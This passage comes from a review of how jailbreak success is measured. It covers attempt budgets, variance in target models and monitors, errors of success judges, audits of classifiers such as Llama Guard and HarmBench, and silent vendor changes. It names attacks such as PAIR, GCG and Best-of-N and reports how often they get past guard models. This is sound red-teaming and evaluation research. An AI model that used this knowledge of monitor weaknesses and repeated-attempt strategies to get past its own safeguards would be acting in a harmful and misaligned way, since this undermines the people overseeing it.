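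Even with a shared budget, the ranking of attacks depends on the target. With 100 responses each from GPT-4o, TAP was ahead of Best-of-N by 85.0% to 54.5%. The total number of model calls also differs, because TAP uses a second language model to write its prompts and Best-of-N doesn't. He and colleagues report those extra calls separately. They chose the target's responses as the main budget because every attack needs them, anyone can count them, and a real attacker who sends too many harmful requests risks losing access.

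Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, recommend holding either the budget or the success rate fixed, and keeping single-trial and many-trial results separate. They point out that many-trial attacks also benefit from the success judge's false positives, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to count a failed attack as a success.

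More attempts per request don't make up for a small number of requests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% interval of about 42% to 58% for the success rate. Sending each request another hundred times improves the estimate for those 150 requests but adds no information about other requests.

An attack's own settings create another hidden budget. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should report results for every configuration they test. They propose two measures:

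- variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate
- union coverage = the share of goals on which at least one configuration succeeded

The first test used PAIR, an attack in which a language model revises the prompt over several rounds, with three templates and up to three rounds. On Mistral-7B, the best of the nine configurations succeeded on 69% of 100 goals, and the mean success rate was 39.7%. At least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of the goals. The second attack, bijection learning, had 36 configurations. On the same model, the best configuration succeeded on 81% of goals, the mean was 15.9%, and for every goal at least one configuration succeeded.

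Variant sensitivity was 0.425 for PAIR and 0.803 for bijection learning, so reporting only the best setting exaggerates typical performance much more for bijection learning. Union coverage is harder to interpret because it is also an any-of-36 rate. If the target's answers are random, running the best configuration 36 times would also cover more than 81% of the goals. To show that variety matters, a tester would have to compare the union with those 36 repeated runs.

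### Jailbreaks that must work every time

Some researchers count a jailbreak only if it works on all K attempts. The corresponding rate is

all-of-K rate = (1/n) Σ p_i^K

which falls as K grows. A jailbreak that succeeds half the time on every goal has an any-of-10 rate of 99.9% and an all-of-10 rate of 0.1%.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) use a rule of this kind in *The Great Pretender*. They tested four attacks on five open-weight models, with two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as success judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten, instead of one, lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in the main comparison, though the abstract reports a drop of up to 30. PAIR's success rate fell from 96% to 80%.

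The drop disappeared when the success judge ran at temperature 0, so it came from the judge's changing verdicts and not from the target model. The paper instead presents the drop as evidence that jailbreaks work inconsistently. At a judge temperature of 1.0, the drop was much larger, and the success rate of one attack, Crescendo, fell from 86% to 32% under the ten-out-of-ten rule. The sizes are uncertain because the evaluation set had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a result by ten points.

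*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured variation in the target models more directly. Larsen sent 876 plain harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Across the 20 runs, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the target model. Merging partial help with one of the other two labels reduced the average share of such requests from 24.9% to between 11.4% and 17.8%, so much of the variation was between refusal and partial help.

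Higher temperatures made the labels less stable. On average, 7.8% of requests changed label between seeds at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single response matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time.

Larsen concludes that single-shot tests are unreliable. They are unreliable for deciding whether a model refuses a particular request, but less so for estimating an average over hundreds of requests, because chance refusals and compliances partly cancel out. One response per request gives an unbiased estimate of the one-shot rate at the chosen temperature. It gives no information about how much the probability of compliance varies between requests, which the any-of-K rate depends on.

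In his data, only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%) produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs. For those that did, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two. A one-shot rate therefore averages over a few requests that succeed quickly and a large majority that may never succeed.

### Temperature zero and identical answers

Testers often set the temperature to 0 to make their results repeatable. Beyer and colleagues object that deployed chatbots usually sample their answers, so a model that refuses at temperature 0 may still comply a noticeable fraction of the time in real use. A jailbreak found at temperature 0 may also fail when the operator uses sampling.

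Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee repeatability. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on which other requests the hardware is processing at the same time. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then change.

Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two hosted models, ten times each, at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larsen saw similar differences between models running on his own hardware. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text on all five runs for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

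A model can word its answers differently and still make the same decision. Many of the varied answers were still refusals, since only 9.2% of requests to Qwen 2.5 received different labels across attempts at temperature 0. Some of those label changes came from the success judge, which ran at a higher temperature. The judge gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 Qwen requests whose five responses were identical, and to 1 of the 643 such requests for Llama.

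Recording "temperature 0" is not enough to reproduce an individual result, because the verdict can still vary between runs. To measure this variation, a tester can send a sample of the prompts several times and report how often the verdict changed.

### When the monitor's verdict also varies

A monitor adds a second source of randomness, and the effect of repeated attempts depends on whether its verdict stays fixed. Suppose a target model gives a harmful answer to 2% of the jailbreaks that reach it. One monitor passes every prompt half the time, with a fresh random verdict on each attempt. Another always passes half of the prompts and always blocks the rest. The end-to-end success rates are:

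| Monitor's verdict | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn on every attempt | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Fixed for each prompt | 1% | 9% | 43% |

A one-shot test can't distinguish these monitors, although the second one blocks half of the prompts however often the attacker sends them.

Guard models are often closer to the fixed case and LLM judges to the random one. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent identical inputs to several monitors more than once. The LLM judges changed between 4.0% and 8.6% of their verdicts, while Llama Guard 3 gave the same verdicts every time on one of the tasks. Li, Huang and colleagues compare the effect of every attack with this background rate. This is sensible in a transfer study, because an LLM judge that changes 6% of its verdicts on identical inputs may pass 5% of previously blocked prompts without a jailbreak.

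The background rate also varies from item to item. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's were reversals, meaning they went against the model's own majority. But GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 tasks, and the median reversal rate was 4%. Ten repeats could therefore hardly produce a reversal on more than 72% of tasks, whereas they would do so on 78% if every verdict had a 14% chance of being a reversal.

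Yagubyan's tasks concern general quality, and he deliberately chose answers close in quality, so a monitor judging blatantly harmful text should reverse its judgement less often. At temperature 0 the reversal rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Even these remaining reversals may not be purely random, because the main experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between trials and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever came first.

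The results in *The Great Pretender* can also be read as a test of Llama Guard 3 as an output guard, which would block any response it labelled harmful. For PAIR, the guard labelled 96% of responses harmful in a single run and 80% harmful in all ten runs. The share it would have passed at least once therefore rises from 4% with one run to 20% with ten, although some of those responses may have been harmless. Fixing the guard's temperature at 0 removed the increase.

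Operators can reduce this variation by running the monitor several times and taking the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability on average. A tester should match the deployed system. If the operator runs the monitor once per exchange, a study that takes the majority of 11 verdicts measures a more stable monitor than the one in use.

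### What counts as an attempt

Two studies can both report an any-of-100 rate and still give the monitor different numbers of chances to fail. One may draw 100 responses to the same prompt, while the other may write 100 prompts for the same goal and draw one response to each. An input guard that always gives the same verdict on the same text is effectively tested once in the first study and 100 times in the second. Angell and colleagues' δ is of the first type.

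Repeating a prompt tests an output guard again, even if the guard always gives the same verdict on the same text, because the target model produces new text on each attempt.

The budget used by He and colleagues also needs adjusting for a monitored system. It counts responses from the target model, so if an input guard blocks 95 of 100 prompts, only five count toward the budget. Counting every submission to the complete system, blocked or not, would avoid this and better reflect how much suspicious activity the operator could see.

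A study of monitors should therefore report how many prompts it sent for each goal, how many responses it sampled for each prompt, and how many verdicts it collected from the monitor. It should also report when an attack stopped. If an attack stops as soon as the monitor passes a prompt, it may end before the target model gives a harmful answer, which lowers the end-to-end rate without affecting the guard pass rate.

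### Response length

Testers usually limit how many tokens the target model may produce. A low limit can cut off an answer before the harmful part, so that an output guard and a success judge both correctly label the truncated text safe.

The evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) measured success rates on 15 target models with limits from 256 to 4,096 tokens and found that the rates changed little, with the highest at 2,048. But Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work by the developers of HarmBench in which measured success fell as the target produced more tokens. They suggest that the success judge's errors may vary with the length of the answer. If so, the effect of a limit would depend on both the judge and the target, and one study's result might not hold in another.

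When the target's response is long, the monitor and the success judge can also read different amounts of it. Suppose the target writes 1,000 tokens and the harmful part begins after the first 600. If the monitor reads only the first 512 tokens and the judge reads everything, the tester records a successful attack that the monitor had no chance to catch. If the monitor reads everything and the judge reads only the first 512, the tester records no success, whether or not the monitor catches the harmful part.

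Beyer and colleagues found no common standard for response length. Some studies fix how many tokens the target generates, and others fix how many the success judge reads. They favour letting the target finish its answer and judging all of it, since chatbot users normally see complete answers. For an output guard, the equivalent is to give the guard whatever it would receive in the deployed system and the success judge whatever the user would receive.

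## Deciding whether a response was harmful

After the target model answers, a success judge decides whether the attack worked. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares judges from several published studies on the same 330 responses to jailbreaks. According to the paper's own labels, 73 of the responses (22%) were successes. The reported precision and recall imply that one judge would have given a success rate of about 92% and another a rate of 0%.

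Part of that gap comes from the judges' different criteria. The judge used for the 92% figure counts a relevant response if it supplies any of the requested information or merely agrees to help. Huang and colleagues counted a response only if it gave a complete answer.

### What each kind of judge counts

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that test language models by attacking them. To judge responses, 39 papers used trained classifiers, 35 used language models, 14 used refusal keywords and 13 used people, with some papers using several methods. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none, so the judging method often determined what counted as a success.

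A keyword judge counts a response as a success unless it contains a phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it doesn't check whether the response contains anything harmful. In *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a keyword judge wrongly counted 64.2% of harmless responses as successes. The figure was this high partly because 100 of the 300 test items had harmless prompts, which a model has no reason to refuse. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a keyword judge agreed with three language-model judges barely more often than chance (Cohen's kappa between 0.071 and 0.126).

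Trained classifiers learn different standards from their labelled examples. The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, checks whether the response is an instance of the behaviour the attacker asked for. Llama Guard checks whether the text is unsafe. OpenAI's Moderation classifier reads the response without the request and has no category for misinformation. When Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story as violent, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody.

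A language model can also grade responses against a written rubric. In the rubric from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), the model decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

which runs from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is as vague and unconvincing as possible.

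The tester still has to choose a cutoff. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to one judge's 1-to-5 scores for the same 1,040 responses. Counting a score of 3 or more as a success gave a success rate of 4.6%. Counting only a 5, as Wang and colleagues did in their guardrail tests, gave 1.3%.

Results also depend on which model applies the rubric. Huang and colleagues found that the StrongREJECT rubric, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, caught only 26% of the successful jailbreaks in their set, for an F1 of 37.5%. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, applied the rubric to the same set with an uncensored Qwen model and got an F1 of 85.0%. The two studies used different temperatures and may have used different cutoffs, so the grader might not account for all the difference.

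Human labellers also apply different standards. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the instructions would fail in practice. Wan and colleagues varied their standard with the request. They counted a response about weapons or hacking as harmful if it gave steps, whether or not the steps would work, but counted a fake news story as harmful only if it could cause harm.

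### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can change the measured success rate. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, with 50 AdvBench requests for each combination of attack and model. They scored the responses with three judges: a keyword list, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, and Qwen3-30B applying the StrongREJECT rubric. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models, in per cent.

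| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| In-context examples | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translating requests into less common languages has the highest success rate of any attack when responses are scored by the keywords or the classifier, but the lowest when they are scored by the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those successes contained no answer.

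The three judges have no consistent order from lenient to strict. DeepInception, which uses a fictional scenario, had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric. On Vicuna, persuasion succeeded for all 50 requests under the rubric but only 46 under the keyword list, presumably because some of the harmful answers also contained a listed refusal phrase.

Nguyen and colleagues never checked the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels, so the table can't show which column is most accurate. Qwen3 also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, which may have favoured those attacks. The comparison is also uneven because the classifier saw only one response per request, chosen by a separate scoring model, whereas the other two judges could count any of the responses. That difference can't explain the translation result, because the rubric score used the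 best of four responses and still gave only 4 successes in 150.

### How a judge's errors change the rate

Once a tester has fixed the definition of success, the effect of a judge's mistakes is easy to calculate. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of really harmful responses that it counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts. Harmful responses make up a share a of the total and add TPR × a to the reported rate. Harmless ones make up the remaining 1 − a and add FPR × (1 − a). As Chouldechova and colleagues show, this gives

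expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

If the true rate is 5%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% will flag 14% of responses as harmful, 4.5% correctly and 9.5% incorrectly. A judge with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1% will flag about 4.5%, which is much closer to the true rate, although it misses three times as many harmful responses. The table shows the results for both judges at other true rates.

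| True rate | 90% TPR, 10% FPR: reported | Share of successes that are false | 70% TPR, 1% FPR: reported | Share of successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 92% | 1.7% | 59% |
| 5% | 14.0% | 68% | 4.5% | 21% |
| 20% | 26.0% | 31% | 14.8% | 5% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 10% | 35.5% | 1% |

False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they are with a good monitor. Suppose a monitor cuts the true success rate from 20% to 1%. The rate measured with the first judge would fall from 26% to about 11%, so a 20-fold reduction would look like a drop of a little more than half.

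The size of this problem depends on how many exchanges the monitor blocks, because the tester can count a blocked exchange as a failed attack without running the judge. If d is the share of attacks whose answers reach the user, the expected rate becomes TPR × a + FPR × (d − a). With a true rate of 1%, the expected rate under the first judge is 10.8% if the monitor delivers every answer but only 1.8% if it blocks 90% of them. The judge's false positives are therefore a bigger risk with a guard like the original Llama Guard, which passed most of the jailbreaks in Wang and colleagues' tests and left the target model to refuse them.

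Some judges in use make even more errors. The panel of judges for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and wrongly flags 37.9% of safe ones. By the formula, a system with a true unsafe-response rate of 5% would have a measured rate of about 40%. The benchmark's developers advise against treating its unsafe-response rates as precise, and they grade each system against a fixed reference.

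Grading against a reference works well only if the judge makes similar errors on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge grades 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly misses on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second. In a real case they cite, two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of refusing for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models.

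### Eight judges at a true rate near 5%

Wan and colleagues measured these errors directly. They ran GCG on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with 520 requests each, and one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses. Only 48 were successes. Results for four of their eight judges were:

| Judge | Counted as successes | Of these, false | Real successes missed | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 48 | – | – | 4.6% |
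| Refusal keywords | 68 | 27 | 7 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 20 | 3 | 6.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 45 | 35 | 5.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 6 | 21 | 3.2% |

Of these four, OpenAI Moderation comes closest to the success rate based on human judgments, yet more than three quarters of the successes it counts are false. The rates are close because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. A plausible reported rate is therefore weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

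The errors also changed which model looked safer. By the human labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the HarmBench classifier, the rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, largely because it missed 14 harmful Llama-3 responses to requests for misinformation. With OpenAI Moderation, they were 3.5% and 7.7%. It flagged 34 harmless Llama-3 responses, 32 of which contained refusal phrases, mostly in reply to requests about bombs or weapons.

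These counts depend on one person's labels, and another labeller might have used a different threshold for harm. Wan and colleagues also left the list of hazard categories out of their Llama Guard prompt, so Llama Guard's results may not match those of a standard installation.

### False alarms over many attempts

The false alarms that Beyer and colleagues warned about in many-trial attacks can add up quickly. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would count 39.5% of an attack's goals as achieved after 50 attempts at each, even if every response was harmless. They assume that the false alarms are independent, and the total grows more slowly if the alarms cluster on a few requests.

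*Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models how success grows with repeated sampling, used a guard model, Granite Guardian 3.0 2B, to judge success. On the 20 hardest prompts, almost all of the jailbreaks that the guard counted were false, and they made up about 1.4% of the responses. If each prompt had that false alarm rate, 50 attempts at each would produce at least one false success on about half of them. A tester who gives an attacker many attempts against a strong monitor could therefore record a substantial success rate even if none of the answers were harmful.

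### The March 2026 audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the most pessimistic account of automated judges. The researchers tested four open-weight models on 100 HarmBench requests, both unmodified and with four attacks: GCG, a version of GCG guided by a judge's scores, PAIR and Best-of-N. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and people labelled only responses that scored above 0.5. The research team labelled 2,370 of these responses, and hired annotators labelled 4,272.

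For the main test, the researchers balanced the data so that half of the responses from each combination of model and attack were harmful. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on the 2,746 responses that remained. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge, another of the four judges, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 (0.5 is chance) on Llama's responses, depending on the attack.

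The researchers then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of responses it counted as successes that people also labelled harmful. In the example they highlight, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest afterwards. It made as many as 10,000 attempts per request, so the judge had many chances to count a harmless response as a success.

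The paper gives the number of labels as 6,642 in the abstract but 6,442 in the list of contributions. It also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages are probably swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and the paper says elsewhere that there were fewer responses at each higher level of harm. If so, almost four in five responses that the StrongREJECT judge flagged were harmless.

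Multiplying by precision may also understate Best-of-N's success rate. Suppose precision is 22% and the judge flags five responses to the same request. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is actually harmful is 71%. The audit therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request.

Labelling only flagged responses is a more serious limitation, because a second judge's measured accuracy then depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If 500 of 10,000 responses are harmful, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% is right about 95% of the time. It flags 450 harmful responses and 475 harmless ones, and people label those 925. If a second judge with the same rates makes exactly the same mistakes, it calls all 925 harmful, and its accuracy on a balanced sample of them is 50%. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first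 judge's, its accuracy on that sample is 92.5%.

A judge can be right about most responses and still do no better than chance in the audit. The results are strong evidence that the four judges have trouble with the same responses as StrongREJECT, but they don't show how accurate the judges are in general.

### Why earlier studies reported high agreement

Developers reported much better results when they introduced these judges. *HarmBench* (2024) gives 93.2% agreement with human labels for its main classifier, and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports almost no bias relative to human scores. Later studies tested the HarmBench classifier on other responses, and the results depend heavily on which responses they chose:

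| Labelled responses | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| HarmBench's own validation data | 93.2% |
| Chao and colleagues: 300 responses, 100 of them to harmless prompts | 78.3% |
| Mu: 400 responses from five attacks, including refusals | 88.3% |
| Huang and colleagues: 330 responses without explicit refusals | 80.3% |
| Wan and colleagues: 1,040 GCG responses, mostly refusals | 97.4% |
| March 2026 audit: flagged responses to plain requests, two target models | 45% and 58% |

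The classifier did best on Wan and colleagues' dataset, where it missed 21 of the 48 successful jailbreaks. Refusals are easy to judge, and a judge that labelled every response in that dataset harmless would have agreed with the human labels 95.4% of the time.

Mu's study is the best evidence that judges can do well on harder material. JADES, the most accurate of its six judges, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. Its FPR was 5.8% on the 400 responses and 3.9% on the 330 from Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues had removed easy refusals, so these can't explain the second result. But all 330 responses came from one target model, and none was chosen because it had fooled another judge. JADES's developers also created the set of 400, so its labels may reflect their idea of a successful jailbreak.

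A judge's error rates can change with the writing style of the response. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 labelled responses as stories. People then labelled the stories, and their labels matched the originals. The share of harmful responses missed rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench classifier and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful responses, but its false positive rate rose from 12% to 18%. A judge validated on ordinary answers may therefore undercount successes for an attack that makes the model answer with a story.

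### When the monitor and the judge share mistakes

If a guard model judges the answers it has already passed, the measured success rate will be zero, as explained in the first section. A judge related to the guard model can also understate the rate, though by less.

In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the judge that reported a 0% success rate checked for refusal phrases and then passed the remaining responses to Llama Guard. It missed all 73 successful jailbreaks but still classified 77.9% of responses correctly, because the other 257 were failures. If a company used Llama Guard as its output monitor and a tester used this judge, the monitor would probably let all 73 harmful answers through and the test would record none of them.

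Partial overlap between the judge's and the monitor's errors also lowers the reported rate. Suppose a target model gives 200 harmful answers in 1,000 exchanges and the output monitor misses 40 of them, so the true end-to-end rate is 4%. The success judge misses 20% of harmful answers in general. If its misses are unrelated to the monitor's, it catches 32 of the 40, and the reported rate is 3.2%. If the two models tend to miss the same answers and the judge misses 70% of what the monitor missed, it catches only 12, and the reported rate is 1.2%. The formula should therefore use the judge's TPR on answers the monitor missed, which may be much lower than its published TPR.

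The March 2026 audit suggests that even judges from different developers often get the same responses wrong. Its four judges were each right on 51% to 59% of responses overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the responses that the other three had all got wrong.

The audit doesn't separate shared misses from shared false alarms, which affect a test of a monitor differently. Shared misses hide real harm. With shared false alarms, the monitor blocks harmless answers that the judge would have wrongly counted as harmful, which makes the reported rate more accurate. Both lower the rate, so a tester who gets a lower rate from a related judge can't tell which has happened.

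An input guard reads the prompt and a success judge assesses the response, so their mistakes should overlap less. Some overlap is still likely if the judge is a guard model, because the prompt may also affect its verdict. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on a blank response, its verdict changed with the prompt.

A judge can also influence the attack it scores. If an attack uses the judge's verdicts to improve its prompts, it may end up with prompts that trigger false alarms rather than elicit harmful answers. *HarmBench* therefore forbids attackers from optimising against its main classifier and provides a second classifier, built on a different model, for development. In the audit, human ratings of how harmful the flagged responses were stayed roughly level as the attacks progressed.

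### Using several judges

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and their errors are independent, counting a success only when both agree lowers the false positive rate to 1% and the true positive rate to 81%. If their errors are identical, both rates stay the same. In the audit, the judges' average scores did not clearly correlate with human ratings, and for several requests the judges were nearly unanimous but usually wrong.

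Panels also differ in the kinds of errors they make. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a panel of three judges against 600 human labels. The panel agreed with 89.0% of the labels but missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks. Its FPR was below 3% in every area of harm except chemical threats, where it was 7.6%. The MLCommons panel misses fewer jailbreaks but raises far more false alarms. For a system with a true rate of 10%, the formula gives a reported rate of about 10% with the first panel (assuming an FPR of 3%) and 42% with the MLCommons panel.

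Researchers can use several judges to check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of judge. Wan and colleagues used eight, and under every one, an attack that modifies the target model succeeded more often than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on which of these judges is used, but the size of the gap does. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% for two of the target models, so a smaller difference between attacks on those models could easily come from the choice of judge.

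The audit also tested keeping only requests that judges handle well. Keeping only the 41 best requests raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%, although a caption gives the starting figure as 53%. This makes the measurement more reliable but narrows what it covers. If propaganda is harder to judge than violence, as the audit suggests, a guard that is weak on propaganda could look better once propaganda requests are removed.

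### Human labels and corrections

To measure a judge's errors, a tester needs human labels for both the responses the judge marked as harmful and those it didn't. Suppose the judge marks 700 of 5,000 responses as harmful. The tester labels 200 of the 700 and finds that 64 are harmful, so the judge's precision is about 32% and about 224 of the 700 are harmful. The tester also labels 200 of the other 4,300 and finds one harmful response, which suggests there are about 22 in that group. The corrected success rate is about 4.9%, compared with the judge's 14%.

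The judge's misses are harder to estimate than its false alarms because they are rare among the responses the judge did not count as harmful. If the second sample had contained three harmful responses instead of one, the corrected rate would have risen to 5.8%. The audit's correction uses only precision, so it leaves out any successful jailbreaks that the judge missed.

If someone has already measured the judge's TPR and FPR, the tester can solve the formula for the true rate:

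a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a reported rate of 14%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the true rate is 5%. This result is sensitive to small errors in the FPR when the reported rate is close to the FPR. An FPR of 8% would make the true rate 7.3%, and an FPR of 12% would make it 2.6%.

Precision doesn't carry over well from one test to another because it depends on how common harmful responses are. The judge in this example has a precision of 90% when half of the responses are harmful, but 32% when 5% are. A tester who measured precision without a monitor and applied it to results with one would therefore correct too little for false positives. TPR and FPR don't depend on the true rate in the same way, but they can change with the target model and the attack, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each.

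Human labels also contain errors. Chao and colleagues' three experts agreed about 95% of the time, and Wan and colleagues point out that someone without programming experience may be unable to tell whether code would work. If labellers disagree on 5% of responses and the true success rate is also about 5%, the uncertainty in the labels is a large fraction of the rate being measured.

A tester could label only the responses that the judges disagree on and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to find mistakes that all the judges share. Wan and colleagues' eight judges disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 responses, and those 112 contained 39 of the 48 real successes.

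## Recording versions and detecting unannounced changes

A tester can keep every setting described so far the same and still get a different result a month later, because the vendor of a hosted model can change the model between tests. Some changes come with a new version name, but others are silent patches, which the vendor doesn't announce.

### What a product name can hide

A hosted product has several parts that the vendor can replace separately, the main one being the language model. A snapshot is a fixed version of that model, usually with a date in its name, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Vendors also offer aliases, shorter names that point to whichever snapshot is current. A tester who uses an alias can end up on a new snapshot without noticing.

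Requesting a dated snapshot of a model doesn't keep the filters around it from changing. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several Claude models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, come with safety classifiers that can decline a request. These classifiers are monitors, but their blocks are easy to confuse with the target model's own refusals because Anthropic labels both "refusal". A separate category field shows which classifier blocked the request, so a tester who saves only the text of each reply can't calculate how often prompts get past the classifiers.

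The product may also send a flagged request to a different model. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, developers can have it retried automatically on an older model, Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 then gives a harmful answer, a careless tester will wrongly record that the jailbreak got past Fable 5's classifiers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar rerouting to GPT-5.2 for requests that look like cyberattacks.

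Vendors can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X.

Some safeguards leave no trace in the reply. The programmer Simon Willison reported an outcry over a safeguard in Fable 5 that made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. Anthropic had mentioned the safeguard in the model's documentation and later agreed to make it visible. Until then, a tester who got a poor answer to such a request couldn't tell whether the model or the safeguard was responsible.

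A provider can treat the same request differently depending on who sends it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that safeguards differ between the API and the coding product Codex, and that customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain face additional blocking of individual requests. For OpenAI's cybersecurity models, the snapshot an alias points to can depend on what access the customer has been approved for. Two laboratories could therefore request the same model name on the same day and test different systems.

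A tester's earlier jailbreaks could also affect later results from the same account. OpenAI warned users of two GPT-5.6 models that sending many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology could temporarily trigger extra checks on every request from the account, including those on other subjects.

### Three snapshots of GPT-3.5

The best-known early evidence comes from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested jailbreaks from its JailbreakHub collection on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5. The table gives success rates in per cent for plain harmful questions and for 55 jailbreaks from the largest groups of similar prompts.

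| Snapshot | Plain questions | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 |

The jailbreaks worked about equally well on the March and June snapshots, but most failed on the November one. Another 129 jailbreaks from smaller groups showed the same pattern, and their average success rate fell from 61.4% in June to 16.2% in November. The rate for plain questions hardly changed, so by November an average jailbreak was less likely to get an answer than a plain question.

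Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as 1 + 1, inside jailbreaks that had stopped working. The November snapshot still refused, which suggests that it was reacting to the jailbreak text and had not just become better at recognising harmful questions. They hypothesised that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

The observations don't show where such a safeguard would be, since either a separate input filter or training the model itself to refuse familiar jailbreaks could produce these refusals. OpenAI released the November snapshot as a separately named version, so this wasn't strictly a silent patch, but it hadn't disclosed why the behaviour changed.

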